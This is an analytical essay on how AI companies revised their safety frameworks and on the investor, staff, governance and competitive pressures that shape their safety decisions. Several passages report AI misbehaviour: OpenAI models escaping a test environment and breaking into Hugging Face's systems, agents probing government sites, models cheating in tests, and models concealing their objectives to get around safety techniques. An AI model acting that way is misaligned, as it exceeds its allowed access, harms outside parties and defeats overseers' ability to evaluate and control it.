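Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", where the score measured the danger left after safeguards. OpenAI could not further develop a model that still scored "critical". The April 2025 version replaced the score with the current test, which is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules have a similar aim, but the 2023 rule required OpenAI to commit to a score, which outsiders could have compared across models.

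The 2025 revision also shortened the list of dangers OpenAI tracks. The 2023 framework had included persuasion, with a Critical level for content able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had rated o1, then one of its leading models, as Medium for persuasion, one level below the one that would have blocked its release. The revision removed the category, with OpenAI arguing that these risks did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing and quoted the old Critical definition in reply. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research.

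OpenAI made its cybersecurity threshold stricter by lowering the capability at which a model counts as Critical. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it had to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI also started to require reports on how it designs and tests its safeguards.

The best-known addition concerns competitors. "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The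 conditions are sensible, and because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, making one quietly would be a clear breach. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the other three conditions, just after a rival had released a powerful product.

OpenAI's mission statement also changed. Its nonprofit's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. The filing for 2024 described it as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The removal of "safely", which critics noticed, is weak evidence that the company's attitude to safety changed. OpenAI's charter had used nearly the same wording, without "safely", since 2018, and the 2025 framework follows the mission with a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" powerful systems. Neither version would have bound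 the company to much, because a mission statement sets no threshold or procedure.

### Google's two changes on one day

Google published its original AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

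On the same day, Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework, which was stricter in several respects. It recommended levels of security against theft and added an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them. A third version, in September 2025, covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier.

In the second version, Google DeepMind also described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its competitor clause two months later, and Anthropic made competitors central to its policy a year after that. By then, all three leading companies had made part of their restraint depend on other firms.

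An outsider could easily check the old weapons pledge, because a contract to build a weapon would have broken it. Employees had also already shown that they would protest. A promise of appropriate oversight is harder to check because it is less clear what would break it.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

Until 2026, the promises about the most dangerous models were mostly hypothetical. That summer, OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's own posts describe a less straightforward sequence of events than the news reports, which connected a pause in training with a "Critical" rating for Astra.

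| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's models escape a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls. |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold. |
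| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. |
| 1 September | OpenAI formally rates Astra Critical. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra. |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

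OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though the delay to its research may have cost more.

It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week stop to the Hugging Face incident and the need to harden its training systems. The evidence about Astra led OpenAI to add further restrictions from 7 August, which *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as an application of the framework. So the framework did affect OpenAI's conduct, but the Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed the company publicly.

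Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is also open to argument. The company did not mention the halt clause in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. The clause applies only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could say that it had done so by August, or that Astra was not Critical until the formal rating of 1 September, four days into the large run. A critic could answer that OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development, even after finding strong signs that the model was Critical. The framework doesn't define how much evidence should trigger a halt, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide.

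OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company released at the Critical level. The rating was based on tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The 2023 rules might also have allowed the release, because they were based on the risk remaining after safeguards, which OpenAI might have scored as medium.

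OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Anthropic, by contrast, said over the summer that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In November, an amended prospectus said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for automated research. A second amendment, on 10 November, said the company had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that a document published a day earlier had said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both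 statements can be true because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's related finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

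When the threshold is met, the current policy calls for ambitious security projects, detailed records of AI development work and a public account of the risks, but it does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic warns that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Under the policy, Anthropic must get outside review of any redacted report that covers a model above the threshold. Read literally, that requirement might not apply yet, because Anthropic based its November statement on future models.

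Under the policy in force until February, reaching the threshold for dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to provide much stronger security, or pause if it could not. The old threshold was worded differently, so nobody can be sure that Anthropic would have reached it in November. Still, this is about as close as the record comes to a case where the original promise would have mattered, and it came less than nine months after the promise was rewritten.

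### Learning from experience or yielding to pressure

The companies say they revised their frameworks because of what they had learned. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI cited more frequent releases, stronger models on the way and a year of research on how to prioritise risks. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account when it published version 3 of its framework. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Governments had done less than it had hoped. The security needed for its highest levels might also be unachievable, since RAND, a research organisation, had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently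 not possible".

Critics see companies giving up promises that had become expensive. There are three kinds of evidence that could help to separate the two explanations.

If companies change promises because they yield to pressure, the changes should come shortly before the promises apply, as in the numerical example. Several changes fit this pattern. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and dropped its unilateral promise less than nine months before it declared the research threshold met. But companies also learn most about a threshold when they are close to it, and a company that discovers a test doesn't work will probably do so while running it. Timing is therefore little evidence of yielding to pressure unless the reason given for the change is also weak.

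Revisions driven by learning should sometimes make rules stricter and sometimes looser, while revisions driven by pressure should mostly loosen them. The record is mixed. Google DeepMind added dangers to those its rules cover, OpenAI made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach and then applied it to an important product, and Anthropic gave its trust new powers. In July 2026, Anthropic also made its research threshold harder to meet by excluding progress that AI had greatly sped up if the overall pace was steady or slowing. It still declared the threshold met four months later, just before its shares went on sale, which a company only looking for ways out would be unlikely to do.

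The companies have mostly strengthened their duties to test, report and cover more dangers. But they have most clearly loosened the rules that could force one company to stop while its rivals continue, which are also the most expensive to keep.

If a company drops a safeguard because it has found a better one, the new safeguard should do the same job. Anthropic's broader case for safety could do the job of the fixed tests it replaced, since a model can do well or badly on a fixed test for reasons that have little to do with danger. But the risk reports and outside reviews that replaced Anthropic's unilateral promise don't do the same job, because they show how dangerous a model is without preventing the company from training it. Google's weapons pledge also had no equivalent replacement.

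Anthropic's reasons also support some of its changes better than others. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how the company measures danger but a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic says it did this with its ASL-3 safeguards, at reasonable cost. It dropped the promise to pause because of its argument about rivals, which is about competitive pressure. Much of what Anthropic says it learned is that it was under pressure and that giving way might be the better course.

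Anthropic claims that pausing alone would make the world less safe, while its critics suspect it would mainly make Anthropic less successful. Both could be true, and either would lead Anthropic not to pause while rivals are close behind. If those rivals adopted strong safeguards, the two motives would lead to different conduct. Anthropic has promised in writing to match such safeguards and to delay its own models until it does. If it then rewrote that promise too, it would be very hard to defend the explanation that it revises its commitments because of what it has learned.

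## Pressures inside the company: investors, boards and staff

Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. Even without rivals, a company would still have investors who want a return, managers with targets and staff who own shares. Few of these people argue against safety, but all of them can make it harder for the company to delay.

### How investors' money affects a release

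Suppose a company plans to release a model in March, and in February its safety staff ask for six more weeks of testing. Investors have already influenced the executives' decision, even though no investor attends the meeting where they make it.

A frontier AI company has to pay for computers long before the models they train earn anything, so it sells shares, borrows, or signs long contracts with suppliers. Investors ask for rights in return, including some over governance. Before Anthropic's listing, holders of its preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. As loops notes, an earlier charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement.

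Other investors attach conditions to their money. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as AMD's chips reached agreed delivery and deployment milestones. Under a deal like that, a company that builds more slowly gets its money later. Zinner adds that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

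The company has to earn enough to pay its bills, so its executives set revenue targets. Product managers turn the targets into launch dates, and people who meet those dates get bonuses and promotions. Most staff also own shares, which will probably be worth more if the launch goes well. By February, nearly everyone at the meeting, including the safety staff who asked for the delay, has a personal reason to prefer a March launch.

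These pressures do not determine the decision. The company can keep selling its older model while it tests the new one, and executives who control the votes can miss a target without being voted out. But the March date is the default, so somebody has to argue for the six weeks.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Bonuses and promotions can also damage work that nobody meant to discourage. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employee divides limited attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the employee shifts some attention to it from the other. They give the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

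When a company ships a product, it knows within weeks how many people use it and what they pay. Safety work is much harder to measure, because its best result is that an accident doesn't happen, and usually nobody can tell whether the accident would have happened without that work.

In a simple version of the model, the employer can't measure the second task at all and staff don't mind risk. The best bonus for an extra hour of shipping work is then:

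best bonus = value of the shipping hour − (safety hours lost × value of a safety hour)

Suppose an hour of shipping work is worth $500 to the company and takes 0.6 hours away from safety work. If a safety hour is worth $600, the best bonus for an hour of shipping is 500 − (0.6 × 600), or $140. If a safety hour is worth $1,000, the same calculation gives −$100, so the company should pay no bonus for shipping and would gain by discouraging some of it. When the best bonus is positive, the risk of a bad quarter makes it smaller, because most people dislike having their pay depend on luck.

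Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract, even when part of the job is easy to measure, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Many AI researchers probably would. Some took their jobs because they worry about AI, so they will lose less interest in safety than their colleagues when the company rewards something else.

A company could try to measure safety too, for example by counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests. This helps if the count tracks the real danger. If it doesn't, staff have a reason to improve the count and neglect whatever it leaves out.

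Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the jobs, so that some people do the measurable work and others do the work that is hard to measure. An AI company can set up a safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. But someone senior still has to weigh the team's objections against a revenue forecast, and that person's pay may depend on the forecast.

### Drift without a decision

The employer in the bonus example designs the rewards badly. A company can also become less careful even when every shareholder would prefer it to stay careful. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), and a takeover bid is the clearest case.

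Say a cautious company's shares are worth $100 each. A buyer who would abandon the caution offers $105, and the change would do $20 of harm to other people for every share. The shareholders care about strangers half as much as about themselves. If they voted on the company's policy, they would weigh a gain of $5 per share against a harm that counts as $10, and choose caution. But a shareholder with 100 shares gains $500 by selling them to the buyer, and her sale has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds. So she sells, the others reason the same way, and the takeover goes through even though none of them wanted it.

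*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that their unusual structures would probably not prevent it. Takeovers are mostly ruled out at both companies because outside shareholders can't hand control to a buyer. But the reasoning also applies to people who never sell shares in a takeover. An engineer who joins the company with the fastest launches is certain to get the higher salary, but has almost no effect on how careful the industry is. The same goes for a fund manager who buys that company's shares.

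Hart and Zingales thought that shareholders should vote on company policy, so that their moral views could count. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of the general vote, so the other shareholders could not outvote them. This arrangement can protect the company's safety commitments only if the founders stay committed to them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a kind of drift that can happen without a bonus or a buyer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold.

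Engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage the rings. The design did not allow for any erosion, but they found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the rings still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. When later flights showed more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

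Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". By her account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The schedule mattered because it had shaped what everybody regarded as normal. By the last evening, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required them to prove that it was safe.

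Something similar could happen at an AI company. A model cheats in a test, staff find a plausible cause and fix it, and the company reports that the risk remains low. The next model cheats a little more, and staff compare it with the model they have already approved. Anthropic's prospectus has a warning that fits this pattern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result".

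Safety frameworks are supposed to prevent this by setting thresholds in advance, so that they don't move each time staff accept another anomaly. This works only if the company leaves the thresholds alone. Outsiders can't easily establish whether any AI company has normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense. She had the records of an official investigation, and nobody has had comparable access to an AI company's internal debates.

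### What a benefit corporation can and cannot do

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted legal structures to resist these pressures, and both are public benefit corporations. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the purpose of this form with Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. The price was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders left them little choice but to accept, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed that objection, so the form helps against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described.

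The public benefit corporation form mostly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit rather than requiring them to. Delaware law protects a director's decision about how to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit if it was informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. This test would protect a board from shareholder lawsuits if it delayed a dangerous model, but in most cases it would also protect a board that released one.

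The public benefit corporation form also does not create a body that could overrule management. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have ignored the public purpose. Listing has made this easier, because holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares qualify, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. But shareholders rarely have a financial reason to sue a company for putting too much weight on profit, and courts have seldom had to decide how directors must balance profit against the public purpose. Anthropic thought the form insufficient because it does not make directors accountable to the public, so it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

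### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
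| T | The trust, through one share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's main power is to choose and remove most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust does not manage the company or set its strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block some major decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms that govern it.

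The trust's existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms, and only have to notify a board committee in advance. Investors therefore can't fill the trust with their own people. Of the four trustees at the time of the listing, one ran a global health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had chaired the US Federal Reserve, and one taught physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

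The trust is less independent of management. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might like a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would hire them, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he had been too friendly to management.

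Vacancies can also weaken the trust. It had the right to choose a majority of the board, but in early October it had filled only three of its four seats, and shareholders had chosen the other three directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, loops found.

The 2023 design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Since the listing, the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust, and both groups have a lot of money in Anthropic's shares. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

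Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have overruled management. This could be because the trust has never needed to intervene, or because it would not intervene even if it needed to.

### OpenAI's nonprofit after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final deal in October 2025 removed the limits on returns but kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

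The Foundation's formal powers over safety are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. It appoints and can remove all of OpenAI's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is stricter than a benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests.

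The weakness is that mostly the same people sat on both boards. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the two attorneys general, so it cannot drop them as easily as it can rewrite its safety framework. But it can ask the attorneys general to modify them, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that it might well do so if the structure made it difficult to list on the stock market at a reasonable price.

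OpenAI's nonprofit has overruled management at least once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days. The nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss him but had no replacement for the company's staff and computers. The 2025 agreement stated the nonprofit's legal powers more clearly but did little about this lack of a replacement.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gave it far more money and many more people with a stake in its revenue. The public offering raised about $81 billion, and seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of it.

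The company had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, according to its amended filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion of this by the end of September 2027, according to Zinner. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. Without growth, a year of revenue would fall slightly short of a year of these payments, even before salaries.

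Anthropic's computing commitments are the strongest financial pressure on its safety decisions, regardless of who holds the votes. The company owes $70.7 billion a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks if spread evenly, whether or not it trains a new model. During a delay, it can still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research. But the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and the company expects much of that growth to come from new models.

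The offering also relieved some of the pressure. Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. That and the new money add up to roughly three and a half times what falls due in the next year, so the company could survive a delay of several months. A long pause would be harder to survive, because most of the $895 billion falls due after that.

Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic after it told them, on the first page of its prospectus, that its directors must balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests. This counts against the strongest version of some critics' argument that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier, because investors will fund somebody else if a company hesitates. Anthropic also warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of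 votes. These disclosures will make it hard for shareholders who later object to a delay for safety to claim that they weren't warned.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a disaster. These warnings give even a selfish shareholder a reason to want some caution.

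But investors may have bought the shares because they expected the mission to cost them little. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors bought in because of the plan to use AI to improve AI, stopping that work for safety reasons would disappoint them much more than a few weeks of extra testing would.

### What the share price can and cannot tell

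Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One price move isn't enough to show that investors reward caution.

Other news could have caused the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because the technology seemed more powerful. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed new rules for the whole industry in the post that announced the delay. Investors might have expected those rules to hold back rivals as well.

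Even if the delay caused the rise, investors may have liked something other than the caution. They could have been relieved that the delay wasn't longer, or concluded that a model that needed such care must be very good.

The shares were moving a lot anyway. On 20 November, their second day of trading, they rose from near $83 to close at $88.91, also about 7%. To isolate the effect of an announcement, economists subtract the return they would have expected from the general market that day, then check whether the remainder is unusual for that share. They normally estimate this from months of past prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days. Better evidence would come from many delays at several companies, including some long enough to cost a significant amount of money.

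The rise may still have mattered inside Anthropic, because executives who had worried that the market would react badly to any delay now had one example in which it didn't.

OpenAI took the opposite course. In September, Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If he meant it, one of the two leading companies gave up or postponed a great deal of money because it believed that public shareholders would make safety work harder.

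There are reasons for doubt. A company can postpone an offering because it fears a low price, but cite safety because that sounds better. OpenAI's existing shareholders also still want a return while it stays private, and they might become more impatient because they have fewer ways of selling before a listing. Postponing the offering also didn't require OpenAI to slow any model. It had released Astra, its first model with a "Critical" rating, nine days before Altman's remarks became public.

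### Staff as a force in the other direction

Employees have more power at AI companies than at companies in most other industries, because few people can do their jobs and rival companies will hire them at once. They can use that power to push for safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A month later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

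Companies can also use shares to keep staff quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Shares can also give staff a reason to oppose the side arguing for safety in a dispute, as they may have done when employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. A stock market listing may make employees more independent, since someone who has sold her shares has less money at stake if she resigns or complains.

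Staff concern became much more visible in 2026. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic, and a coalition declared that it was not a safe AI company. Days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at the protest. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

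The Axios report uses the word "many" without giving a number, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees see models that outsiders can't, and they lose money if their warnings reduce the company's value. That makes their warnings more credible than a company's own statement that it takes safety seriously.

Six days later Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had caused it. The timing suggests that pressure from staff may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic could have been preparing the delay for weeks.

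He also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to work indefinitely on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this is better than asking the same people to both ship models and work on safety, because an engineer whose whole job is security doesn't have to choose between the two. How long the arrangement lasts will depend partly on whether those engineers get promoted at the same rate as colleagues who stayed on their old teams.

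When a worried researcher resigns, the public learns something and the company may have to explain itself. But the company also loses someone who would have objected at the next meeting, and the colleagues who remain are, on average, slightly more comfortable with what it is doing. A series of resignations meant to make a company more cautious could therefore make it less so. A researcher who stays avoids this only if she keeps objecting and doesn't start to see what she objects to as normal.

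## Competition between AI companies

Staff who ask for a delay often hear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. That November, it delayed its next model even though no rival had agreed to do the same. The delay is more surprising if rivalry makes slowing down irrational than if it only makes it risky.

### Two games

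Two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one point more than slowing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will slow still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing.

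Now lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers avoid a company that looks reckless. A company that expects its rival to slow does better by slowing too (3 against 2.5), while a company that expects its rival to race should still race (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual slowing is stable, but so is mutual racing. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when:

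3p + (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

This gives p > 2/3. A company that estimates p at 60% should race, even though both companies would be better off if both slowed.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used this comparison to identify what makes cooperation on safety easier. They wrote that companies cooperate more easily if they trust each other more, gain more from slowing together, lose less by slowing alone, gain less by racing alone, and would all be worse off if everybody raced. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 1 to 1.5 reduces the trust a company needs from 67% to 50%.

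Fear of a shared disaster is not enough by itself to make both companies slow down. If mutual racing in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is so dangerous that it is worth only 0.5 to each company, each does best by slowing if its rival is sure to race and racing if its rival is sure to slow. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, but races permanently once the other betrays it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that betrays its rival gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. Betrayal therefore has no net benefit if the company expects at least one later round on average, which means at least a 50% chance that the game continues after each round. But if one round could give a company an irreversible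 lead, the later rounds hardly matter. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would have this effect.

### Which game the companies are playing

A company that arrives first can hire scarce researchers, buy scarce chips and sign up customers who find it hard to leave. The closer the leaders are, the more likely a small cut in safety work is to change who is ahead. Both effects give a company more reason to race ahead on its own. But later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so being first may be worth less than companies think.

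Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping clinical trials. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They thought these restraints were weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

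Companies may also disagree about the payoffs from racing. A company that thinks the dangers are small will expect to gain a lot from it. A more cautious rival will notice this, expect nobody to match its restraint, and race too, even though it would have slowed down alongside a company that shared its fears.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The leading American companies are closely matched, which encourages racing. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, politicians turned against the whole industry. If an accident at one company leads to stricter rules for all, every company gains less from racing, even the one that might have won.

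### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled companies that choose how much safety to give up. Their model has n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
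- The team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals.

A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choices.

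In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because its own AI would be just as likely to work as the rival's. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when:

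s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

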